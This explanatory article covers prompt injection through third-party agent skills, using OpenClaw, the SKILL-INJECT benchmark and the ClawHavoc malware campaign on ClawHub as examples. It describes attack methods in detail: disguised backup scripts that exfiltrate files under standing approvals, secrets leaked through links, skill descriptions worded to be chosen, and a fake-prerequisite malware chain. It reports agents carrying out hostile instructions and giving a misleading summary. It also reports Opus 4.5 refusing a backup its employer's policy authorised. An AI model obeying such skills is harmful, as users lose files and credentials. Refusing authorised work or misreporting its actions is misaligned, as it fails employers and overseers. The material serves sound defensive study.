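# Prompt injection and unintended command execution through third-party agent skills

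## Agents, skills and the permissions they share

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction. If the model can only write replies, the harm is usually a bad reply. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a shell (the program that carries out typed commands), a web browser or a mail account. If an agent follows an attacker's text, it can run commands its user never asked for, and those commands can access the user's files and accounts.

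Many agents also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Anyone can write and publish a skill, so a user who installs one gives the agent text, and often code, written by a stranger.

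### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's electricity bill and report the total. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The software around the model assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request.
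2. The model reads all of this and writes an output. Here the output is a tool call, a short structured request to search the user's files for the word "electricity".
3. The software runs the search. The model only produces text and cannot open a file itself.
4. The software adds the search result to the context window as more text, then calls the model again.

The loop repeats, perhaps with a second tool call that opens the bill, until the model replies without calling a tool.

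An attacker can influence the model through step 4, which puts the contents of the bill in the same context window as the user's request. The model chooses its next tool call based on everything in that window. If the bill contains an instruction to forward the user's other bills to some address, that instruction can influence the choice. So can text in a web page, an email or the error message of a failed command. The harm occurs in step 3, when the software runs whatever call the model wrote.

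### What a skill contains and when the model reads it

SKILL.md is the only file a skill must have. It opens with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Li and colleagues print an example named "pdf-processing", which is described as extracting text and tables from PDF files. Its instructions tell the agent to run an extraction script from the skill's folder, to call a different script if the user wants files merged, and to download a PDF first if it is on the network. The folder can also hold templates, data files and further instruction files.

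Nothing checks that a skill's instructions match its description, so a skill whose header describes PDF extraction can contain instructions to do anything. The standard includes an optional header field, allowed-tools, where an author can list the tools the skill may use, but products are free to ignore it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field when it authorises tool use, but Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) does not read it. A user who installs a skill because of its modest list of tools may be relying on a restriction that has no effect.

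An agent with a hundred skills could not keep all their instructions in its context window without crowding out the task. The format therefore loads skills in stages, which its designers call progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt. When a request arrives, the model compares it with those descriptions, and if a skill seems relevant, the agent reads the body of its SKILL.md into the context window. The agent reads the skill's other files only when the instructions refer to them. However, it can run a script without reading it, in which case only the script's output enters the context window.

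So a skill has some hold on the agent before anybody uses it. Its description is already in the prompt, and the author of the skill wrote that description. Clawdbot, as the assistant OpenClaw called itself in early 2026, published the exact cost in characters:

length of the skill list = 195 + Σ (97 + name + description + location)

The sum runs over the eligible skills, and each word in the brackets stands for the length of that field. Forty skills whose fields total 150 characters each would add 10,075 characters to every session. The skills' authors write all of that text except the fixed markup and the file locations. A hostile sentence in a description reaches the model even if the skill is never activated, and reviewers are most likely to skim that part of the file.

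*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) describes Claude Code as loading the skill descriptions into the system prompt. According to *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), the list is instead part of a tool's definition, and the tool returns the body of SKILL.md as its response. This difference would matter little to an attacker, since the model reads both tool definitions and the system prompt before it acts on a request. A difference in OpenClaw is more useful. According to *Skills*, the project's guide to the format, a setting can keep a skill out of the model's normal prompt, so that it loads only when the user names it.

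A skill's author can also exploit the selection step. The model picks a skill by judging how well its description fits the request, with no register of verified names to check, so an author can word a description to match as many requests as possible. The skill's author controls everything the model knows about the skill when it chooses, but the request still comes from the user, so Li and colleagues' claim that the author controls both inputs to this decision seems too strong.

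### Registries and MCP servers

Users mostly find skills on registries, public sites that list them for installation. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, and skills.sh serves a range of agents. Li and colleagues report that such marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of packages and that the major ones require no security review before publication. Installation takes one command. OpenClaw puts the new skill in the agent's workspace folder by default. This folder has the highest loading priority, so a downloaded skill is loaded instead of a bundled skill with the same name. OpenClaw logs a warning when that happens.

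Agents also gain abilities from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. This standard dates from November 2024 and was meant to save developers from building a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool. An MCP server declares each tool with named parameters of fixed types, and the model fills in their values. A skill is less structured, since its author can write any procedure in plain language. The declared parameters keep instructions and data partly separate, which skills do not. However, they don't control where the server runs, and many servers run on the user's own machine with the user's access.

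### OpenClaw, the running example

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that users run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through a messaging app. It supplies the agent loop and the tools, and the user connects a language model such as Claude or GPT. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it took its present name at the end of January 2026. *OpenClaw security 101* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that the project had more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its surge in popularity that January.

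OpenClaw is designed around a single long-running process, the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* lists the channels it manages, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. All incoming messages are converted to a common format, and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* notes that voice notes are transcribed before the model sees them. The Gateway then passes each message to an agent runtime. According to ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, the runtime assembles the context from past sessions and memory, calls the model and executes its tool calls. Users commonly connect email, calendars and a browser as well.

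All these connections need credentials, and OpenClaw keeps most of them in one folder in the user's home directory, `~/.openclaw`. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* describes the folder's layout and advises users to assume that anything in it may contain secrets or private data.

| What OpenClaw stores | Where in `~/.openclaw` |
|---|---|
| Settings, which may include access tokens for the Gateway | `openclaw.json` |
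| The WhatsApp login | `credentials/` |
| Login tokens for MCP servers | `state/openclaw.sqlite` |
| Logins for the model providers, and session transcripts | a database for each agent, under `agents/` |
| Long-term memory and daily notes | `workspace/MEMORY.md` and `workspace/memory/` |

Tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack can be stored in the settings file or in the environment, the set of named values that a program receives when it starts. In February 2026, Adversa AI described storage in plain text and JSON files, and the project has since moved part of it into databases. This adds little protection, because the account that runs OpenClaw can open a database file as easily as a text file. To avoid keeping a password or key in the settings as plain text, users can replace it with a reference that OpenClaw resolves into memory. This is optional for each credential, and OpenClaw's developers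 warn that the agent can still read any plain-text credential in a file it can inspect.

The agent's memory files are ordinary text, and the agent writes to them when the user asks it to remember something. OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* explains that the software loads MEMORY.md at the start of every direct-message session, together with the notes from today and yesterday. If a hostile instruction gets the agent to add a line to MEMORY.md, that line returns to the context window in later sessions, even after the message that carried the instruction is gone. Anything the agent wrote there while following a bad skill also remains after the skill is removed.

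### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection reaches an agent by two routes. In direct injection, the author of a skill writes the hostile instructions into the skill itself. In indirect injection, the skill may be perfectly honest, or there may be no skill at all, and the instructions sit in content that the agent retrieves in the course of its work. (Outside the literature on skills, "direct injection" often means a hostile prompt that a user types into a chatbot.)

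OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry adversarial instructions, even if only the owner can message the assistant. Many users expect such an agent to be safe, but the owner's innocent request to summarise a web page is enough to bring in an attacker's text.

Li and colleagues point out that skills lack the separation between instructions and data that can protect databases from SQL injection. A database program that builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor typed is open to this attack, because the visitor can type a piece of query language and the database will execute it. The program can prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's input through separate channels, so that the database never interprets the input as part of the query. With a skill, the author's instructions and the data the skill works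 on reach the model as one stretch of natural language, and the model processes both in the same way.

Developers do label untrusted text; OpenClaw, for example, wraps retrieved content in markers that identify it as external and untrusted. It also removes character sequences that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn, which blocks one way of forging a message from the developer. But the markers are also text, and their effect depends on the model's training to treat marked passages with suspicion. Nothing in the loop prevents the model from following a marked instruction, whereas a database that receives a visitor's input through a separate channel cannot execute it.

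Training gives models some resistance to prompt injection. OpenClaw's developers cite a public contest held in 2026, with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. Among models from 2025, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low, but the contest counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so they exclude harmful actions left visible. Attackers can also retry. At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time, though real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one wording may well resist similar ones. The developers add that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have published success rates above 80% against the best defences available.

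An email is supposed to contain information, so a command inside it looks out of place, and a filter can search for it. A command in a skill doesn't stand out, because the user installed the skill for the agent to follow. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that defences that work by detecting instructions in data cannot apply to skills, because a skill consists entirely of instructions. They also observe that an attacker may have to refine a hostile line in an email or on a website repeatedly before a model complies, whereas a line in a skill already has the authority it needs.

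A defender could try to separate the instructions that belong in a skill from those that do not, but that requires an independent account of what the skill is for. The only account available is the skill's description, a sentence or two written by the same author. An instruction in a document skill to "save a copy of the finished file to the team's server" is exactly what one company wants and theft at another.

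### Inherited permissions

If an attacker's text gets the model to write a tool call that the user would never have approved, how much that call can do depends on the access the agent already had.

For example, a developer's laptop holds an SSH private key, a file that proves her identity to remote servers. The file's permissions allow only her account to read it. When she starts an agent, it runs as her account, and so do the shell it starts and the command that shell runs to print the key file. The operating system therefore allows the command to read the file. Every component has worked as intended, so there is no bug for a software update to fix. An attacker who got the agent to run the same command would need neither a flaw in the operating system nor a stolen password.

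In step 4 of the loop, the printed key enters the context window. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the key has now left the laptop, although no attacker has received it yet.

An agent inherits the user's access to online accounts in the same way. A mail service treats any request with a valid token as the user's, and it cannot detect that text on a web page prompted the request. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, access network services and, if given a messaging channel, send messages to anyone. In the default set-up for a single trusted user, it runs commands on the host without asking for approval. The developers describe most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They do not treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability in OpenClaw unless it gets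 past a policy, a login or a sandbox (an environment that limits what a process can reach). This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, and it leaves the user to decide how much a manipulated model can access.

Several arrangements that look like limits on an agent's access do not limit it. The file permissions OpenClaw recommends for `~/.openclaw` protect it from other accounts on the machine, but not from an agent running as the owner. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* (2026) describes the workspace as the default working directory, "not a hard sandbox", because a command that gives a file's full path can reach the rest of the computer. Operators can also use a list to restrict which skills an agent sees, but the developers caution that this list does not restrict the shell.

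Skills may even be able to read each other's secrets. In early 2026, Clawdbot placed the access keys a user had configured for individual skills in the environment at the start of each run and removed them when the run ended. Programs normally pass their environment to the commands they start, so unless the software filtered it, a command that one skill prompted could have read another skill's key.

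Li and colleagues define *A* as the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* as the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The user looks at *D* when deciding whether to install the skill, but installing it grants *A* in every later session. The skill can therefore take actions in *A* that are outside *D* and that nobody considered. For a PDF skill on a developer's laptop, these include reading the private key.

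The size of *A* depends on where the agent runs. The same skill runs in a sandbox when used through Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local privileges when used in Claude Code without the optional isolation. Whether a skill can read a user's keys therefore depends on the particular installation.

### Persuasive text and running code

A malicious skill can attack through text or through code, and the two fail in different ways. Hostile text works only if the model follows it. The model may ignore the text, refuse it or mention it to the user, and the outcome can vary between attempts and between models. An attack success rate measures how often such text works, and better training can lower that rate.

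Once a script in a skill's folder starts, it runs with the account's permissions and doesn't need to persuade the model to do anything. The model usually doesn't know what the script contains, because the agent can run it without reading it. A script that converts a file and also copies the user's passwords can return only "conversion complete", and the model will pass that on without knowing about the passwords. The contest figures for Claude and Gemini are therefore little help in judging the risk from a skill that includes a hostile script. The model's only chance to intervene is at the tool call that starts the script, which looks like an ordinary step in the job the user asked for.

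Most real attacks need both instructions and scripts. An instruction in SKILL.md starts the script, and it can be bland, since a legitimate skill would also contain a line like "run the converter in this folder". Sometimes the text targets the user instead of the model, as with skills that list malware among the programs to install first. A script can also give the model new instructions when it finishes, because its output returns to the context window as text. The model receives them as the result of its own tool call.

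## An altered presentation skill and the SKILL-INJECT benchmark

In October 2025, Schmotz and colleagues built an attack by adding a harmless-looking instruction and a malicious script to a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint files. The instruction, a single line marked as important, told the agent to run a backup script after editing a presentation. That script, in the skill's folder, uploaded the finished presentation to an outside server.

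They then asked Claude Code to change a slide in a sample presentation. Claude Code changed the slide, ran the script and ended with a summary that called the upload a backup, the term used in the skill.

### Four steps and three approvals

Claude Code asked the user's permission before several of these actions. Each time, the user could allow the action once or allow it and tell Claude Code not to ask again. The latter creates a standing approval, which is a permission that the agent reuses without a new prompt. The researchers chose it whenever they could. The session went like this:

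1. Claude Code asked to use the presentation skill.
2. It asked to run a Python command, which it needed to edit the slide.
3. It asked to run another Python command for the same job.
4. It ran the backup script without asking.

The skill edits slides by running short Python programs. The backup script was also a Python program, so the approvals from steps 2 and 3 covered it. Schmotz and colleagues write that authorisation was "usually" in place by the time of the upload, so the approvals may not always have carried over.

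A careful user could have caught the attack before step 1 by reading the skill. The added line was visible but looked routine, and the file's destination appeared only in the script. Few people would read that far. The presentation skill in a later benchmark is about 253,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel.

Steps 2 and 3 had fewer warning signs, because the commands on screen really were for editing the slide. The mistake there was to accept the wider permission. If the user had answered with a plain "yes", Claude Code would have had to ask again at step 4, and the prompt would have shown a backup script that nobody had requested. This was probably the best chance to stop the upload, though many users would approve a backup without thinking about it. The researchers point out that a call to a script with a harmless name looks less suspicious than a visible request to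 a web address. The summary mentioned a backup only after the file had been uploaded.

In further tests, the attack worked whether the hostile line was in the skill's description or in the body of SKILL.md. It also worked without a separate script, with the upload code written into the skill's text.

### The same skill in the web interface

Schmotz and colleagues also added the altered skill to Claude's web interface. The script ran there, but its upload failed. The environment allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers, which programmers use to download software libraries.

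The researchers then changed the attack so that it needed no network access. The new version got Claude to add a link to its answer, with a password from the presentation's last slide in the link's address. A browser sends the full address to the server when a user opens a link, so one click would have given the attacker the password. The network limit therefore stopped the automatic theft of a whole file, but a user could still leak a short secret by clicking, and in Claude Code the attacker didn't need a click.

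### How much the test can support

The demonstration used one skill and two Anthropic products. Schmotz and colleagues don't report how many times they ran the test, so it gives no success rate. It also assumes a user who doesn't read the skill and who chooses "don't ask again" at every prompt. Many users do behave like that, but the test doesn't measure how many.

Claude Code has also changed since then. By September 2026 its default was "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) blocks tool calls that look dangerous, while other checks inspect tool results for injected instructions. It is unclear whether auto mode would stop the backup script. The classifier might block the upload because the server is unfamiliar, or allow it because the installed skill asks for a backup.

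### How SKILL-INJECT works

SKILL-INJECT, a benchmark released in February 2026, measures how often attacks of this kind succeed. It contains 23 skills and 71 hostile instructions, which its designers combined with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases.

Thirty of the instructions, used in 76 test cases, are "obvious", meaning that no legitimate employer would authorise them. They include deleting the whole file system, encrypting the user's files for ransom and sending phishing messages to every contact. The other 41 instructions, used in 126 cases, include the October backup and are "contextual", meaning that they may be right or wrong depending on where the agent works.

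The attacker in the benchmark has limited access. In the basic version, the attacker can insert text into the body of SKILL.md. In other versions, the attacker can also add one script to the folder or control one sentence of the skill's description. The attacker has no control over the user's request or the agent's software. The designers didn't tune the injected instructions to particular models, and they expect a real attacker who did so would succeed more often.

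Each test runs in an isolated container with only the files for that task. When the agent stops, a separate language model examines its final answer, the working folder and a record of every shell command. This judge decides whether the agent finished the user's task and, separately, whether it carried out the hostile instruction. The command record matters because an agent's own account can be misleading, as the October summary was.

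The designers ran OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, and Google's in its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Each score therefore reflects both the model and the software it ran in.

### One instruction at two companies

Suppose an employee asks an agent to add a slide to a sales presentation. The agent loads a presentation skill, which tells it to back up the finished file to "our central server" by running a script.

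At one company, the administrator has added a policy to the system prompt that approves backups to the central server, gives the server's address and requires a backup after every change. An agent that skips the backup fails to follow its instructions.

At another company, the policy forbids file transfers to unapproved destinations, and the agent is supposed to report them to the security officer. An agent that uploads the same presentation there has leaked a company document. The employee's request, the skill and the script are identical in both cases, so inspecting the skill alone can't give the right answer for both companies. The second company's policy doesn't name the server, so the agent also has to recognise that a skill can't approve a destination merely by calling it "ours".

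SKILL-INJECT runs every contextual case with a policy that authorises the instruction, with one that forbids it, and with no policy. A perfect agent would always carry out the instruction when it is authorised and never when it is forbidden. The cases without a policy have no clear target, and the designers acknowledge that an agent that refuses too often in them would be less useful.

### Results by model

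The table gives the share of cases in which each model carried out the inserted instruction. A dash means the designers list no result for that model on obvious instructions.

| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 75.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.1% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
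| GPT-5.2 | 36.6% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.0% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

Without a policy, seven of the eight models with both scores carried out obvious instructions more often than contextual ones, the reverse of what one would hope. This may be partly because "obvious" describes an instruction's effect more than its wording. For example, one obvious instruction tells the agent to run a file integrity check, using a script that deletes the user's files.

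A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is less capable. Haiku 4.5 has the best figures in several columns, but without a policy it completed only 64.8% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The older GPT-4 had the lowest attack success rate, largely because many of the skills were too long for its context window.

A policy forbidding the action cut the share of instructions carried out from 30.2% to 6.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 26.6% to 7.2% for Opus 4.5. The share barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

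The gap between the last two columns measures how well an agent tells the two companies apart, and a perfect agent would have a gap of 100 points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini has the largest gap, at 29.5 points, but it still uploads the file in nearly half of the forbidden cases.

Opus 4.5 has a negative gap, because it carried out fewer of the instructions when the policy authorised them (1.4%) than when the policy forbade them. The designers suggest that the policy made the model more suspicious because it appeared to approve exactly the action that the skill instructed. In one run, a user wanted a new code repository, and the skill included an instruction to back it up to a location that the policy had approved. Opus 4.5 created the repository, refused the backup and described both the skill's instruction and the policy as malicious. This behaviour is safe if an attacker wrote the policy, but if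 the employer wrote it, the agent is ignoring its employer.

### Scripts, descriptions and position

Moving the hostile part into a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The models often ran the script without reading it.

An attacker can also gain an advantage through the skill's description. When the designers added a sentence to the description and tested three models, the average attack success rate rose from 46.8% to 64.5% without a policy. With a policy that forbade the action, it rose from 26.1% to 43.7%, so the added sentence almost cancelled the benefit of the policy. The October demonstration found no difference between the description and the body, but it only tested whether the attack worked in each place, so it could not have detected a difference in rates.

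The designers also gave the attacker up to several tries per instruction, varying the skill, the user's task and the line's position in the file. Depending on the model, between 72.2% and 97.2% of the obvious instructions succeeded at least once. The designers conclude that position matters most, but the evidence is weak. With five tries that varied only the position, half the models had lower success rates than in the single-run test, although more tries on the same cases should not reduce the chance of at least one success. The two tests used different sets of instructions and different judges, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of position.

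### Disagreements in the published figures

SKILL-INJECT's exact percentages are uncertain because its text and tables don't match. For contextual instructions without a policy, the text gives a range from 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash), while the detailed table gives 8.6% and 67.6% for the same models. The text also reports an average increase of more than 30 points from scripts, while the table shows increases of 18 and 9 points.

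The tables may come from a different version of the test set. The one for obvious instructions lists 82 cases instead of 76. Opus 4.5's 1.4% can't come from single runs of 126 contextual cases, since one success would be 0.8% and two would be 1.6%. It does match two successes in 139 cases.

*SkillSecurer* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing vulnerable skills, gives a third set of figures for the benchmark: 7–17% for Opus 4.5 and 57–83% for Gemini models. In all three sets, Claude models resisted better than Gemini 3 Flash, but the figures don't support a precise claim about how often any one model fails.

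### Later tests of skills

The models tested in SKILL-INJECT date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations. The available later tests of skills still find high attack success rates. *SkillSecurer* cites one in which attacks succeeded 34–57% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also describes SkillJect, a system in which an attacking agent repeatedly rewrites SKILL.md based on the target agent's responses. SKILL-INJECT does not include this kind of tuning.

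*Poisoned Skills*, published in October 2026, found an average success rate of 45% for altered skill files and a maximum of 68.9%. The rate was close to zero with benign prompts. The most vulnerable model failed about five times as often as the least vulnerable. Disguising the hostile text, for example with invisible characters, worked no better than writing it plainly. An attacker can therefore make the text look like a normal part of the skill, and a filter that looks for odd characters will miss it.

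*SkillHarm* (June 2026) tests a delayed attack. The agent completes one task with a poisoned skill, which changes its own files during the task. The testers then carry the changed skill into a second task, where the harm is meant to occur. A program measures success by checking the final state of the environment, such as whether a particular file exists, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The highest success rate was 86.3%. A user who watched only the first task could see no harm and conclude that the skill was safe.

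*SkillHarm* also separates attacks that fail because the agent never reaches the poisoned file from those that fail because the agent notices something suspicious and refuses. Only the refusals are evidence of resistance, but a plain attack success rate counts both as failed attacks.

### What developers measure

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates are often far lower, but the tests place the attack in content the agent retrieves rather than in installed skills.

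Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from its public competitions because they worked against several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition behind the benchmark, in which the hostile instructions were in material such as emails, documents and code repositories.

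Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. For most others, that rate was between 24% and 53%.

Such figures are comparable only within one edition of the benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both from Opus 5's July system card. Gray Swan has since added scenarios and attacks, so the rise from 2.0% to 4.8% does not indicate that Opus 5 became weaker.

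OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that agents processed. Neither figure covers hostile instructions in a skill.

Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker adapts. For coding and for controlling a computer through its screen, it used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed. For web browsing, it used attacks that had worked against an earlier Claude model. The safeguards in the table are checks on tool results and, for the browser, auto mode.

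| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios breached, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

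The same model scores 0.1% on one test and 56.87% on another. The stronger coding attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic considers a much greater advantage than real attackers have. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt.

The coding figures also combine results from two models. When a request triggers Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity content, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened for about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The successful attacks still matter to users, because their files are at risk whichever model answers. The result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests,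 so the two groups aren't a fair comparison.

Opus 4.5 allows the most direct comparison between the two kinds of test because it was evaluated on both. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. In SKILL-INJECT's table, it carried out 41.5% of the obvious instructions, which the benchmark's designers had not tuned to any model. The scenarios differ and the SKILL-INJECT figures are shaky, so the ratio means little. Still, the difference fits the view that a model gives more authority to an installed skill than to a web page, and it is a good reason not to assume that Fable 5.1's 0.1% would hold for skills.

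### Low rates over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.4% and *n* = 15, the formula gives 5.8%, fairly close to the measured rate of 4.8%. It is less accurate as the number of attempts grows. For Opus 4.5, with *p* = 4.7%, it predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, while The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%.

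The formula overshoots because the 4.7% average combines attacks that work quickly with attacks that fail however often the attacker repeats them. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through the screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, success by then would have been practically certain.

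An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim only needs the expected number of successes, which is the number of attempts multiplied by *p*, even if the attempts are not independent. An email that reaches 100,000 agents and succeeds 0.1% of the time would compromise about 100 of them. The benchmark's 0.1% is an average over many attacks, whereas the attacker would choose the most effective email available.

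An attacker doesn't have to send anything again, because the instruction returns to the context window whenever the agent loads the hostile skill. If each attempt had a 7.2% chance of success, which is Opus 4.5's average in SKILL-INJECT when a policy forbids the action, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success over ten presentations would be about 53%. The true figure for a typical instruction is probably lower, for the same reason as before, but one successful upload is enough to leak a confidential file. A user who had given standing approval for Python commands might not see a prompt during any of the ten presentations.

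## ClawHavoc: fake prerequisites on ClawHub

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading skills to ClawHub that included instructions to install a "required" program, which was malware. Koi Security (2026), which looks for malicious packages in software marketplaces, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent called Alex helped with the audit and narrates the report. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, validated every finding.

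The attackers needed little preparation and did not have to exploit a flaw in OpenClaw. According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to January 27 and the start of mass uploads to January 31, the day before Koi disclosed the campaign.

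### A higher count and a lower share

Koi kept scanning as ClawHub grew. By February 16 it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, but the share had fallen:

first audit: 341 / 2,857 = 11.9%

update: 824 / 10,700 = 7.7%

The share fell because the registry grew faster than the number of malicious skills. ClawHub was 3.7 times its earlier size, while Koi's count of malicious skills was 2.4 times as high. If the first audit missed nothing, 483 of the about 7,800 skills added between the two counts (6.2%) were malicious. That is roughly 30 malicious skills a day, so the lower share doesn't mean the attackers were giving up.

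The second figure is less certain because ClawHub was deleting malicious skills during these weeks. Antiy counted only 3,498 skills on the site on February 5, after a large clean-up. Koi's count of 824 malicious skills may include some that had already been deleted, while the total of 10,700 may include only skills that were still available. If so, less than 7.7% of the skills available on February 16 were malicious.

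A user's risk also depended on what they were looking for. Koi's list includes 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 29 skills named to catch people who mistype the name of ClawHub's command-line program. Koi's category counts add up to 345, ten more than the campaign's total, so some of them must be wrong or overlap. By February 16, Koi had seen about 25 more categories, including fake security scanners. Somebody searching for a cryptocurrency wallet tracker probably faced a risk above 12%, though Koi doesn't report how many legitimate wallet trackers there were.

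### From the prerequisite to the theft

A typical ClawHavoc skill was presented as an ordinary tool, such as one for summarizing YouTube videos. Its documentation looked professional and could run to 500–700 lines. Antiy suspects the attackers generated it with AI. In a "Prerequisites" section, the attackers claimed that the skill needed a helper program to work. A name such as "openclaw-agent" made the program look like part of OpenClaw, but it belonged to the attackers.

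On Windows, the instructions directed the user to download a password-protected compressed archive from GitHub and included the password. The password protection kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the archive's contents. The archive contained a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, which could record keystrokes.

On a Mac, the skill linked to a page on a code-sharing site that gave the user a command to copy into Terminal. When run, the command displayed an official-looking web address but never visited it. It then decoded a second, disguised command, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script downloaded and started the malware.

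The script also removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files. Meller (2026) explains in *From magic to malware* that Gatekeeper, the Mac's built-in malware check, does not scan programs without this mark. Meller, who works for the password-manager company 1Password, found such a chain in a "Twitter" skill that was then the most downloaded on ClawHub.

The skill itself contained little for a scanner to detect because the harmful program arrived only at the end of the chain. VirusTotal is a Google service that checks a file with many antivirus engines at once. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill from the campaign that no engine flagged, although 16 flagged the Mac program it eventually led to.

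Koi identified that program as Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, an infostealer that criminals rent out on Telegram for $500–1,000 a month. VirusTotal, Antiy and the security company Trend Micro also identified it as AMOS. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) instead calls it a probable new strain of another infostealer, NovaStealer.

According to Koi, AMOS steals:

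- passwords from the keychain, where macOS stores passwords, keys and certificates
- data from Chrome, Safari, Firefox and other browsers
- more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- SSH keys and the history of commands typed in the shell
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- files from the desktop, the documents folder and other common places

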